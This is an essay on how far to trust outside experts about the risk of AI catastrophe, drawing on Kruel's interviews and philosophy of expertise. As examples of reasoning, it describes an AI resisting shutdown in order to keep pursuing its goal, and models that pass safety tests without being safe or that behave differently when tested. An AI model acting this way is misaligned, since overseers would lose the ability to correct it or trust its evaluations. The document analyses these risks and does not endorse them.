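# How much weight to give outside experts' opinions on AI risk

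## The question and how it arose

People who work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence tend to rate that risk higher than capable people who do not work on it. By 2024 the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development. Other people who know a lot about computers, forecasting or philosophy think extinction is unlikely, and some think the idea is silly. How much should their doubts lower the estimate of someone who works on the risk? And whom should a bystander believe if he cannot check the arguments?

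In 2010, Alexander Kruel, a German reader of the discussion site LessWrong, posted a long message there titled "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?" The Icelandic AI institute IIIM later introduced him as a self-proclaimed transhumanist and skeptic in *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*. Although he gave the SIAI money, he wrote that he could follow much of its argument but could not judge it.

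The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was founded in 2000. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had founded LessWrong. Its supporters argued that a machine with roughly human abilities could improve its own design until it far surpassed people. They thought that such a machine would probably destroy what humans value unless its builders had worked out beforehand how to prevent this, and that hardly anyone was working on the problem. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had handed its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to end the confusion between the two organizations' names. MIRI (2013) said its mission remained "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society."

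Kruel complained that the institute's estimates rested on one another, and he called the result a castle in the air. Each step looked reasonable if he granted the one before, but he could not find the data supporting them, and he suspected that a consistent story about the future might be only a story. He also saw no third-party examination or peer review, although people were donating considerable sums. He asked why, if the danger was real, the people who seemed best placed to agree were not raising the alarm or at least supporting the institute. He named the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The post had drawn more than 500 comments by January 2011, and in many of them insiders referred him back to Yudkowsky's essays.

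The silence of famous people is poor evidence that they disagree, which weakens his point. In an essay on the subject, Vinge had in fact named human extinction as a possible outcome. Carl Shulman, another commenter, brought up the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought human-level AI somewhat more likely than not by 2100 and took the possible disasters seriously. Chalmers had published nothing on the topic before the Singularity Summit invited him to speak, and he reported a stigma around it that came partly from science fiction and partly from the early failures of AI research.

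Shulman relayed two estimates from Hanson. The first was about 1% for the scenario that people most associated with Yudkowsky, in which a very small group builds an AI that quickly takes over the world. The second was for existential risk from AI of every kind, and Hanson would say only that his figure, after more thought, would be somewhere between 1% and 50%. Someone who had heard only the first estimate would have counted Hanson as a sceptic. Kruel replied that this was just the sort of informed, contrarian, third-party opinion he had been missing.

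### Kruel asks the experts

In 2011 Kruel began to collect such opinions himself. He emailed professors and other researchers, told them that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic position, and asked for permission to publish their answers on LessWrong. He also offered them reading on the questions. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), whose title uses Kruel's screen name, dates the series from 2011 to 2013. *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, counts 37 experts and puts the end of the series a little earlier, probably in 2012.

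One question concerned extinction directly. Kruel asked what probability the expert assigned to "the possibility of human extinction as a result of badly done AI", and added the notation P(human extinction | badly done AI). The vertical bar means "given that". He was asking how likely extinction would be if somebody had already built AI of this kind, which is a different thing from the chance that AI will in fact kill everyone. To get from one to the other, a respondent has to multiply by the chance that anyone builds it:

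P(extinction from such AI) = P(extinction | such AI) × P(such AI)

A researcher who answered 1% and thought there was a 50% chance of such a system ever existing would have an overall estimate of 0.5%.

Kruel also defined "badly done" in a peculiar way, as any "AGI capable of self-modification that is not provably non-dangerous". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities across many kinds of task rather than in one. Nobody had a safety proof for such a system, so the definition covered almost every self-modifying AGI that anyone might build, although "badly done" suggests botched engineering. In a later version he dropped "badly done" and asked about extinction within 100 years, so experts in different rounds answered slightly different questions.

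The answers ran from one end of the scale to the other:

- Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, gave zero and called the whole idea ludicrous.
- Tim Finin, a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, gave 0.001, or one in a thousand.
- Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, gave less than 1%, and described his answers as wild guesses.
- Peter Gacs, a computer scientist, gave a figure near 1%.
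- Michael G. Dyer, a professor of AI, was certain that humans would lose their dominance. On extinction he gave no number, but thought that people would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

Pei Wang, who works on AGI, refused to give a number, saying that the word "probability" had no mathematical meaning here. AI Impacts concludes that most respondents found extinction implausible, though it describes its selection of replies as arbitrary.

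That is limited evidence of what AI researchers thought at the time. Kruel chose whom to write to, and many of them declined. His first round had three named interviews and eleven anonymous replies from people who declined to answer or to have their answers published. One of the eleven supported asking experts for probabilities, but only well-informed experts, and he did not consider himself one. Another said that his employer forbade it, and a third thought speculating about AI was a waste of time. Nobody knows what probabilities these people would have given. Kruel also interviewed Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who was already familiar with the institute's way of thinking and considered AI the leading existential risk.

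Kruel also asked experts by what year they would give a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that AI was roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no catastrophe prevented it. Twenty people answered in full, and their median dates were 2025, 2035 and 2070. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a standing panel made in spring 2026, using a much more demanding definition of AGI than Kruel's. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050.

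Kruel's respondents expected human-level AI within about 25 years, but in their answers about extinction, most did not expect it to kill anyone. So they disagreed with the SIAI because of what they thought would happen once the technology arrived, not because they thought it was centuries away. Skill at building AI systems may count for less on that question.

Part of Kruel's puzzle is out of date, because some well-known AI researchers have now publicly expressed concern about AI risk. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna 2015) already pointed readers to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander of what the most prestigious researchers in the field thought. In May 2023 a group of scientists and company heads signed a statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to compare the risk with pandemics and nuclear war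 (Michigan Public 2023). The signatories listed by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the statement, include Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. But the statement gives no probability of extinction, so a person could sign it in good faith whether they put the risk at 2% or at 60%.

His other complaint has held up better. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who took the subject seriously, said some years later that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given how much effort people were investing because of them. According to the institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, very few sceptical experts had fully engaged with the case.

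### Insiders, outsiders and three kinds of distance

A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability he gives to it. The *weight* of somebody else's estimate is how far it should move that credence. Suppose a safety researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and then learns that a thoughtful economist puts it at 1%. If the economist's estimate has no weight, the researcher stays at 20%. If it has full weight, he drops to 1%, whatever he thinks of the economist's reasons. Going halfway would bring him to 10.5%. The dispute is about where between 20% and 1% he should end up. This matters in practice because a fall to 2% might lead someone to change careers, whereas a fall to 19% would change nobody's plans.

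An *insider* is someone who works on catastrophic AI risk within the community that formed around it. That community includes LessWrong, MIRI, the safety teams of AI companies and much of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. An *outsider* is someone with relevant skill or knowledge who does not belong to that community. Some people are hard to classify, such as Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed. A reader could reasonably call him an insider or an outsider.

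Outsiders are not always sceptics. Dyer, for example, sounded gloomier than many insiders. Insiders also disagree among themselves, so an outsider cannot accept or reject their views as a whole. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, reports that many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but that there was more opposition to such views than the interviewer had expected.

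The word "outsider" also runs together three kinds of distance, which need not go with each other. Somebody can be far from the community, in that his friends, employer and reputation have nothing to do with it. He can be far from the technical field, in that he does not know how AI systems work. Or he can be far from the argument, in that he has never taken in the insiders' reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Here is roughly where three typical outsiders stand:

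| | Distance from the community | Distance from the technical field | Distance from the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning professor | Usually large | Small: he studies and builds these systems | Often large, and hard to know until he tries to restate the argument |
| Superforecaster (a generalist with a top record in tournaments on short-range questions) | Usually large | Usually large | Depends on the hours he has put in, perhaps as a participant in a study |
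| Philosopher | Varies: some have friends or funding there | Usually large | Small if he works on minds or decisions and has read the case, large otherwise |

Hayes is an example of what goes wrong when people mix these up. He knew the technical field far better than Kruel did. But when Kruel asked whether researchers should first work out how to make AI friendly to human values, Hayes replied that a manufactured system would have no emotional stance towards anybody, friendly or unfriendly. The SIAI was worried about machines that pursue some goal very effectively in a world where people happen to be in the way, and such machines would not need feelings. Hayes may still have been right that there was no danger, but his reply suggests that he was unfamiliar with the SIAI's argument when he put the risk at zero.

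### The argument for heavy weight

Kruel never set out a formal argument. He listed clever people who did not seem worried and asked what he was supposed to make of it. Turning his unease into an argument that an insider would have to answer takes four premises:

1. The outsider is competent on this question.
2. He has understood the insiders' case.
3. His errors are not the insiders' errors.
4. An outsider who meets these three conditions should move an insider's credence a good deal.

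Therefore, his estimate deserves heavy weight.

The first premise needs the words "on this question" because somebody may be very good at proving theorems or training neural networks and have no special ability to foresee what a society does with a new technology. The second premise excludes people who reject something that the insiders never claimed. Kruel partly met it by offering his experts reading material, though he could not make them read it.

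The third premise, that outsiders make different mistakes from insiders, is less obvious. If a hundred insiders all learned the subject from the same dozen essays, and those essays contain a mistake, asking another insider will not uncover it. An outsider who learned about the subject another way might, even if he is no cleverer than they are. He will have blind spots too, and a professor whose standing depends on the reputation of AI research has a motive to see no danger in it. The premise still holds as long as his mistakes differ from the insiders'.

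Unlike the others, the fourth premise is a general claim about how people should treat disagreement and has nothing to do with AI. An insider can grant that an economist is able, well read and independent, and still deny that he should change his own estimate much, perhaps because he has examined the economist's reasons and thinks he can see where they fail. If the premise holds, it also applies to outsiders, so an outsider who meets a competent, well-informed insider with different blind spots has the same reason to raise his own estimate.

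It is also hard for one person to satisfy both the second and third premises. The surest way to understand the insiders' case is to spend months reading their work and arguing with them, and anyone who does that is likely to pick up some of their assumptions. Some come to agree, take a job working on the problem, and stop being outsiders.

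## Who is an expert on AI risk

The argument for heavy weight starts from the claim that the outsider is competent on this question. Somebody who cannot judge the question himself will have trouble checking that, and he will have just as much trouble checking the insider. Plato already had Socrates ask whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up the case in which two supposed experts contradict each other and a novice has to choose between them without becoming an expert himself. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

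- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

All five are hard to use on AI risk, for different reasons.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Novices cannot follow the arguments in many expert disputes because they do not know the vocabulary. This is less of a problem with AI risk. Anyone can understand the sentence "a machine with a goal would try to stop people switching it off", but most people cannot tell whether it is true. Goldman suggests that novices in this position watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other does not, the first probably knows more.

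Insiders do fairly well by that test. They had essays ready to answer Kruel's doubts, while Hayes missed the SIAI's point. But the insiders had spent years on the subject, and Hayes was answering an email from a stranger. A person who thinks a topic is silly does not prepare to debate it, even if he is right. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers can mislead, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

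Counting heads has a flaw that Goldman shows with some probability theory. Write H for the disputed claim, and X and Y for two experts who both believe it. How far X's belief should raise the novice's credence depends on a likelihood ratio: the probability that X would believe H if H is true, divided by the probability that he would believe it if H is false. When the novice learns that Y agrees, he multiplies by a ratio for Y:

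[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

Suppose X is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, he will agree with X whether H is true or false, so his agreement leaves the ratio at 3. The ratio also stays at 3 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as he does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if he had some chance of catching X's mistake. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption.

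Even a novice who agrees with Coady has to decide which experts to count. People who work on AI safety are more worried about AI risk than machine-learning researchers are, so his choice of whom to poll largely determines the result.

Credentials do not help a layperson choose which experts to trust on AI risk. Goldman describes credentials as showing that an established authority was satisfied with someone's grasp of its methods and basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning certifies skill in machine learning, but no established authority certifies people as good judges of whether machines will take control. None could do so credibly until someone had shown that they could judge this well.

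A novice can often find out who pays an expert, and Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs to show why they should. Only 5% of the studies that drug companies sponsored reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those that nonprofits sponsored. In AI risk, there are financial interests on both sides. An engineer at an AI company may own shares that would lose value if the public became alarmed, and a safety researcher's salary may depend on donors who think the danger is serious. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because a novice cannot discover it by asking another member of the field. Such a bias could come from competition for funding or from who chooses to enter the field.

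Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Ordinary people today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer gets many such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can tell that she knows something they do not. This does not work for forecasts of extinction. If one comes true, nobody will be left to score it, and a forecaster who gives a probability of extinction by 2100 will probably be dead before anyone can say that it did not happen. Forecasters do have track records on related questions, such as when a machine will pass a given test.

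### Where practice produces good judges

When there is no track record to check, a novice can still ask whether anyone has had the chance to become good at this kind of judgment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly people judge, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who judge well. They set out to write about their disagreements but found few. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if the work environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the professional has had long practice at reading them, with quick and clear feedback.

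Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock-pickers do not meet the conditions, because share prices already reflect any public information that would predict them. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that their judgments are accurate. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

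People who discuss AI risk are asking several questions, one of which is what AI systems can do. The conditions for developing expertise on this question are good, at least for systems that already exist, because people who build or test a model soon learn whether they guessed its abilities correctly and can guess again with the next model. Forecasting the abilities of systems that nobody has built is harder, but someone who forecasts two or three years ahead can check the forecast when that time has passed.

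Researchers who predict how a system will behave in a safety test get plenty of feedback, because they can run the same model through the same situation a thousand times, but they may learn the wrong lesson from it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. Something similar could happen if developers train a model until it passes a test, because it will then pass whether it has become safe or has only learned what the test rewards. If a model can tell a test from real use, a tester may also become very good at predicting behaviour that never occurs outside the laboratory.

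Nobody has had practice at predicting whether AI systems could take control away from people, or whether they would, because it has never happened. A developer who gets it wrong may not have another try. Researchers can test parts of the question, such as how well a system can break into computers or persuade people. But someone still has to judge whether those abilities would be enough for lasting control, and whether governments and companies would react in time. That judgment looks a lot like long-range political forecasting, where Kahneman and Klein say that experts have done no better than untrained newspaper readers.

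The same person can therefore be an expert on one part of AI risk and a novice on another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Their example is auditors, who may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman suspected that people get overconfident when they apply their knowledge to a purpose it does not suit. A safety researcher who predicts test results well may become just as confident about predicting an AI takeover, and an engineer who is often right about how to improve a model may become just as confident that there is nothing to worry about.

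These conditions apply to intuition, but some expertise rests on theory. An astronomer does not need practice to predict the eclipse of 2130, because she has a theory of how the moon moves. Someone with an equally good theory of what advanced AI would do could be an expert on AI takeover without ever having seen one.

### Trespassing on both sides

Linus Pauling won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and when medical researchers tested this and found that it did not work, he accused them of fraud. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of a trespasser, an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence. For Ballantyne, competence requires enough of the field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and a trespasser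 lacks at least one of these.

Pauling's case is simple because cancer treatment clearly belongs to medicine. Other questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized, need evidence or skills from several fields. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, since palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all know part of the answer. AI risk is another, because assessing it takes computer science to explain how the systems learn, economics to estimate how quickly firms would hand work over to them, and political and military knowledge to predict how states would respond.

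A machine-learning engineer who says that AI will never cause a catastrophe is speaking outside his expertise, because that claim is mostly about things other than machine learning. A safety researcher does the same when he says that AI will run most of the economy within a few years, or that a country losing the AI race would bomb its rival's data centres. Economists have studied how long firms take to adopt new machines, and other scholars have studied when states strike first, but few safety researchers have studied either.

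Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to teach him. An engineer who dismisses AI safety research as science fiction is using this defence. Ballantyne accepts it from people who ignore astrology, but adds that calling someone else's field worthless is much easier than being right about it. Another defence is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter, but then he has to explain why informed people still disagree.

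Psychologists have found that skills often transfer poorly, which weakens the remaining defence, that his skills carry over. Insiders will probably find that defence especially tempting, because LessWrong is about how to reason better on any subject. In one study, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling food in the street could not solve similar problems on paper in a school setting. In another, professional historians were better than high-school students at explaining the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents, so some skill carried over, but specialists in American history did better than the other historians. Ballantyne also points out that advice such as "consider both sides" is little help to someone who doesn't know the field well enough to work out what the other side would say.

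Ballantyne recommends that trespassers either learn the other field or become less confident. Becoming less confident can mean raising an estimate, as it would have for Hayes, who put the risk at zero, or lowering it, as it would for an insider at 95%. An expert can also stay within his field by making his claims conditional. An engineer might say, "If companies let these systems run without supervision, failures of this kind will be common", and leave it to others to say whether companies will do that. Ballantyne suspects that nobody can answer most important questions without trespassing, and he suggests doing it with people from the other field.

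In his reply *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That is a fair worry about AI risk, where a community could name the whole question and then treat everyone else as an intruder. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more lenient than Ballantyne. They think trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but they also expect trespassers to know when to defer and to whom. An economist could meet that standard by writing about automation and growth while taking very seriously what engineers say about the machines.

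### What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are qualified to judge

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are pioneers of deep learning, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Deep learning uses neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal connections. Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation, the standard method for making those adjustments, and co-wrote the 2012 paper that started the current boom. LeCun worked in Hinton's research group and then led a Bell Labs project, assisted by Bengio, that used neural networks to read handwritten cheques. The three disagree about whether AI could threaten human existence, which suggests that building neural networks does not qualify people to answer that question. Hinton and Bengio have warned about AI in much the same terms as the safety community, while LeCun remains unconvinced of the danger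 to humanity's existence.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post apparently from 2023, assesses how much trust the three pioneers have earned. They chose neural networks when most AI researchers preferred symbolic methods, which are based on explicit rules and logic, and they persisted through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. Their choice proved right, but they made it largely because the brain is a network, and the post argues that neural networks probably succeed for a different reason. A commenter objected that the brain may succeed for that same reason, in which case the pioneers' reasoning was better than it looks. Like almost everyone else, they also failed to foresee how AI would progress in the few years before the post. The post concludes that they deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any individual expert deserves less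 weight on AI risk than on most other subjects.

The post's author also says that Hinton became worried while working on a learning method modelled on the brain, because he came to think that backpropagation would be better than any such method. Hinton has worked on learning algorithms for decades, so he is well placed to compare the two. But getting from "these machines may learn better than brains do" to "they may take control from us" takes several more steps, which concern what the machines would try to do and what people would let them do. Hinton's work gave him no practice at judging those. Similarly, LeCun speaks from experience if he says that present methods cannot produce a certain ability, but he is guessing like everybody else if he says that people would notice a dangerous machine in time and switch it off.

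A two-to-one majority counts for little, particularly among people who have worked together. But the split shows that someone can know as much as anyone about neural networks and end up on either side, so the disagreement probably comes from something other than differences in that knowledge.

The warnings of 2023 also made it harder to tell insiders from outsiders. Until then, according to *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, critics of the safety community could say that few modern machine-learning experts agreed with it. The post's author had a friend who was unconvinced until he heard Hinton in May 2023. Hinton had reached his view as an outsider. If people now count him as an insider because he holds that view, then no outsider can ever count as agreeing with the insiders. It is better to classify people by whether they were insiders when they formed their opinions.

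AI companies make the line between insiders and outsiders even harder to draw. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced systems, and he takes the risks seriously. Yet in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he makes a complaint that could have come from an outside critic, that "some of the least sensible voices" became prominent in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

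### The case that nobody is an expert

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone is an expert on the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they go through the ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic.

A car insurer can estimate risk from past cases, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that this is a matter of degree, since no past case matches perfectly.

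An expert could instead rely on a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid even though nobody has seen one hit. They use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should come, and data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions shaky, and such a prediction does not address loss of control.

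Lastly, a forecaster could ask people to trust his judgment because he has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they would not believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They add that people cannot tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point.

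Her floor is ε = 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, her average disadvantage is about ε², or 0.0001. Luck moves the average score over N forecasts by about √(0.1/N), so it becomes much smaller than her disadvantage only when N is on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

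That is a serious problem for anyone choosing between 1% and one in a million, but it matters less for choosing between the safety researcher's 20% and the economist's 1%. If a forecaster correctly gives a 20% chance to each of thirty unrelated events, the chance that none of them happens is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. If none did happen, that would be strong evidence that his estimates were too high. For estimates of that size, the main obstacle to testing forecasters is the lack of events similar enough to AI takeover.

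Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches about human extinction from AI better than anyone else's. Their main concern is governments, which they think should not restrict people's freedom based on numbers nobody can justify. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity.

Someone can accept most of this and still deny that the risk is low. A commenter on the essay pointed out that uncertainty means the risk could be higher than estimated as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate it but not why forecasters might underestimate it, because they think the burden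 of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That may be a good rule for making laws, but it does not determine what a private person should believe. They also overstate their case if they mean that no one has special knowledge of any part of the problem. People who test AI systems know things about them that other people do not, even if they cannot turn that knowledge into a probability of extinction.

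If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the overall probability, the first premise of the argument for giving outside experts' opinions heavy weight is false. In that case, neither the economist's 1% nor the safety researcher's 20% is an expert estimate. The researcher has no reason to defer to the economist as an expert, but he also cannot dismiss the economist as less qualified, and he should be ready to change his own figure if he hears a good argument. A bystander should give little weight to either number. This does not mean he should settle on zero, which would be another unsupported estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asked that the policies also do some good if the risk is high.

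The bystander would also have more reason to look at the arguments himself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) explains that Goldman and his successors told novices to assess the experts instead of the issue because they assumed the experts had a significant advantage over novices. If nobody has that advantage on AI takeover, a careful novice loses less by weighing the arguments directly.

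### Fields without an outside test

Goldman's astronomer can prove her skill to people who know no astronomy. Experts cannot do this in fields that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls cognitive islands. A field is a cognitive island if outsiders cannot test who is good at it and it is not linked to another field where they can. Moral judgment is a plausible example, because you need fairly good moral judgment yourself to recognise good moral judgment in somebody else.

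Anyone can check what AI systems can do by watching them succeed or fail. It is much harder to check whether they could take lasting control. Suppose an insider wants to know whether an economist is competent to judge that second question. He may check whether the economist sees why a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off. If the economist has read the argument and finds it weak, the insider concludes that the economist is not very good at this. The economist may think less of the insider for not expecting AI to spread slowly through the economy, as earlier technologies did. Both are using their own opinions about AI to decide who is competent, so both will find that competent people mostly agree with them.

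Nguyen allows that people in this position may find a real expert, but he thinks they can easily fall into what he calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone with slightly bad judgment picks slightly bad experts, learns from them, and then uses his worsened judgment to pick more. He gets no warning, because the people he trusts keep telling him he is right.

Checkable predictions give non-experts some protection against trusting the wrong people. If an insider has repeatedly predicted what next year's AI systems would be able to do, non-experts can check that record without sharing the insider's views about catastrophe. They can also check the record of an economist who has repeatedly predicted how fast firms would adopt a new technology. They would still have to decide how much either record counts on the question of AI takeover, and neither expert can settle that for them.

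## What an outsider's rejection shows when he has not followed the argument

The economist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% may be able to judge the question but be answering a different one. If he thinks safety researchers are afraid of machines that come to hate people, they can learn little from his estimate about the argument they actually make. So the argument for giving his opinion heavy weight also requires that he has understood the insiders' case. Hayes apparently had not, and he was probably not alone, because the case has more steps than it seems to have.

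*Inferential distance* is the number of background steps a listener lacks between what he already accepts and the claim he is asked to judge. In an example from LessWrong's *Inferential Distance*, a biologist could easily explain the evidence for evolution to a physicist who had never heard of the theory, because the physicist already knows how scientists support theories. Someone without that background would need more explanation first.

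Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, argued that people consistently underestimate inferential distance. He traced the habit to prehistory, when people lived in bands of at most 200 and had no writing, so everybody shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they might want water. He claimed that anyone who said something with no obvious support was a liar or a fool. Yudkowsky offers no evidence for this account of prehistory, but his point about modern arguments does not depend on it.

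Yudkowsky imagines a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. That impresses a physicist, who has learned how well simple theories have done since Newton. Other people find it mildly interesting at best and decide that the biologist is too attached to his own idea, while he decides that they are idiots. Yudkowsky thinks that explainers in this position usually go back one step in the argument when they need to go back two or more. He also warns them not to mention the gap, because listeners who hear that they are a dozen steps behind will just feel patronised.

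### Five steps to an off switch

Take the claim that an AI system with a harmless job might try to stop people switching it off. Suppose the job is to run a company's warehouses as cheaply as possible. An insider gets from there to the off switch roughly like this:

1. A system can have a goal without wanting anything. It only has to compare possible actions by their likely results and choose the one that scores best, as a chess program does.
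2. If the system is capable enough, its model of the world will include the people who can switch it off.
3. A system that is off cannot cut warehouse costs, so plans in which it stays on will usually score higher.
4. This has nothing to do with warehouses. A system that was supposed to cure a disease or trade shares would also score worse if somebody switched it off.
5. The builders would have to make the system indifferent to being switched off, without making it so keen on the idea that it switches itself off. Insiders think that nobody knows how to do this reliably.

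A listener who has not followed step 1 thinks the insider is describing a machine that is afraid to die. He replies that machines have no feelings, which would be a good answer if the insider had claimed the machine was afraid. If the insider goes back only one step and says that the system has to stay on to reach its goal, the listener thinks this is more science fiction. A listener who has followed step 1 but not step 4 will suggest choosing a safer goal.

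A person can follow the steps without accepting them. An engineer might doubt that step 1 applies to the systems companies actually build, because a program trained to imitate text need not choose its actions by their results. He might also think step 5 is ordinary engineering. Either objection would give an insider a specific claim to answer.

### Why insiders think they have explained it

Psychologists use the term *curse of knowledge* for the difficulty people have in imagining not knowing something they know. Elizabeth Newton demonstrated it at Stanford in *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions* (1990), in which some people tapped out well-known tunes with their fingers while others tried to name them. According to *music monday can you name that tune most likely not* (2019), a blog post about teaching, the tappers predicted that listeners would name 50% of the songs, but the listeners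 named only three of 120, or 2.5%.

The tapper has the melody in his head while he taps, but the listener hears only knocking. Similarly, when an insider who has known for years what "goal" means in step 1 says the word, he thinks of the rest of the argument and assumes the listener does too. The size of Newton's effect probably doesn't carry over to conversation, because her listeners had only a rhythm to go on and couldn't ask questions.

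An insider who overestimates how well he has explained his argument to an economist will think the economist understood and rejected it, when the economist did not follow it. The insider may then lower his own credence too far, or he may decide the economist is stupid and ignore him on subjects where the economist could teach him something.

The tapping experiment also suggests a warning for insiders. The tapper is right that there is a tune, but someone who has repeated an argument many times may have the same sense that it is complete even when a step is missing, because he fills the gap from memory without noticing. An outsider who says he can't follow the argument may have noticed the missing step.

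### What a rejection is worth

Some made-up numbers show how much it matters whether the outsider has followed the argument. Suppose a bystander gives a 50% chance that the insiders' argument is sound and then learns that an outsider rejects it. His new credence should be

P(sound | rejects) = P(rejects | sound) × 0.5 / [P(rejects | sound) × 0.5 + P(rejects | unsound) × 0.5]

An outsider who has not read the argument will probably reject it whatever its merits, because it sounds strange. Suppose he rejects it with probability 0.95 if it is unsound and 0.85 if it is sound. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, so his rejection is only weak evidence against the argument. An outsider who has read and understood the argument can better judge whether it is sound. Suppose he rejects it with probability 0.80 if it is unsound and 0.30 if it is sound. The ratio is then about 2.7, so his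 rejection is stronger evidence.

| Who rejects the argument | Chance of rejecting it if unsound | Chance of rejecting it if sound | Bystander's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who has not read it | 95% | 85% | 47% |
| An outsider who has read and understood it | 80% | 30% | 27% |
| An outsider who is equally likely to be either | 87.5% | 57.5% | 40% |

Nobody has measured these inputs, and different inputs would give different results. The last column gives the credence that the argument is sound, not the chance of a catastrophe. AI could also cause a catastrophe in a way the argument leaves out.

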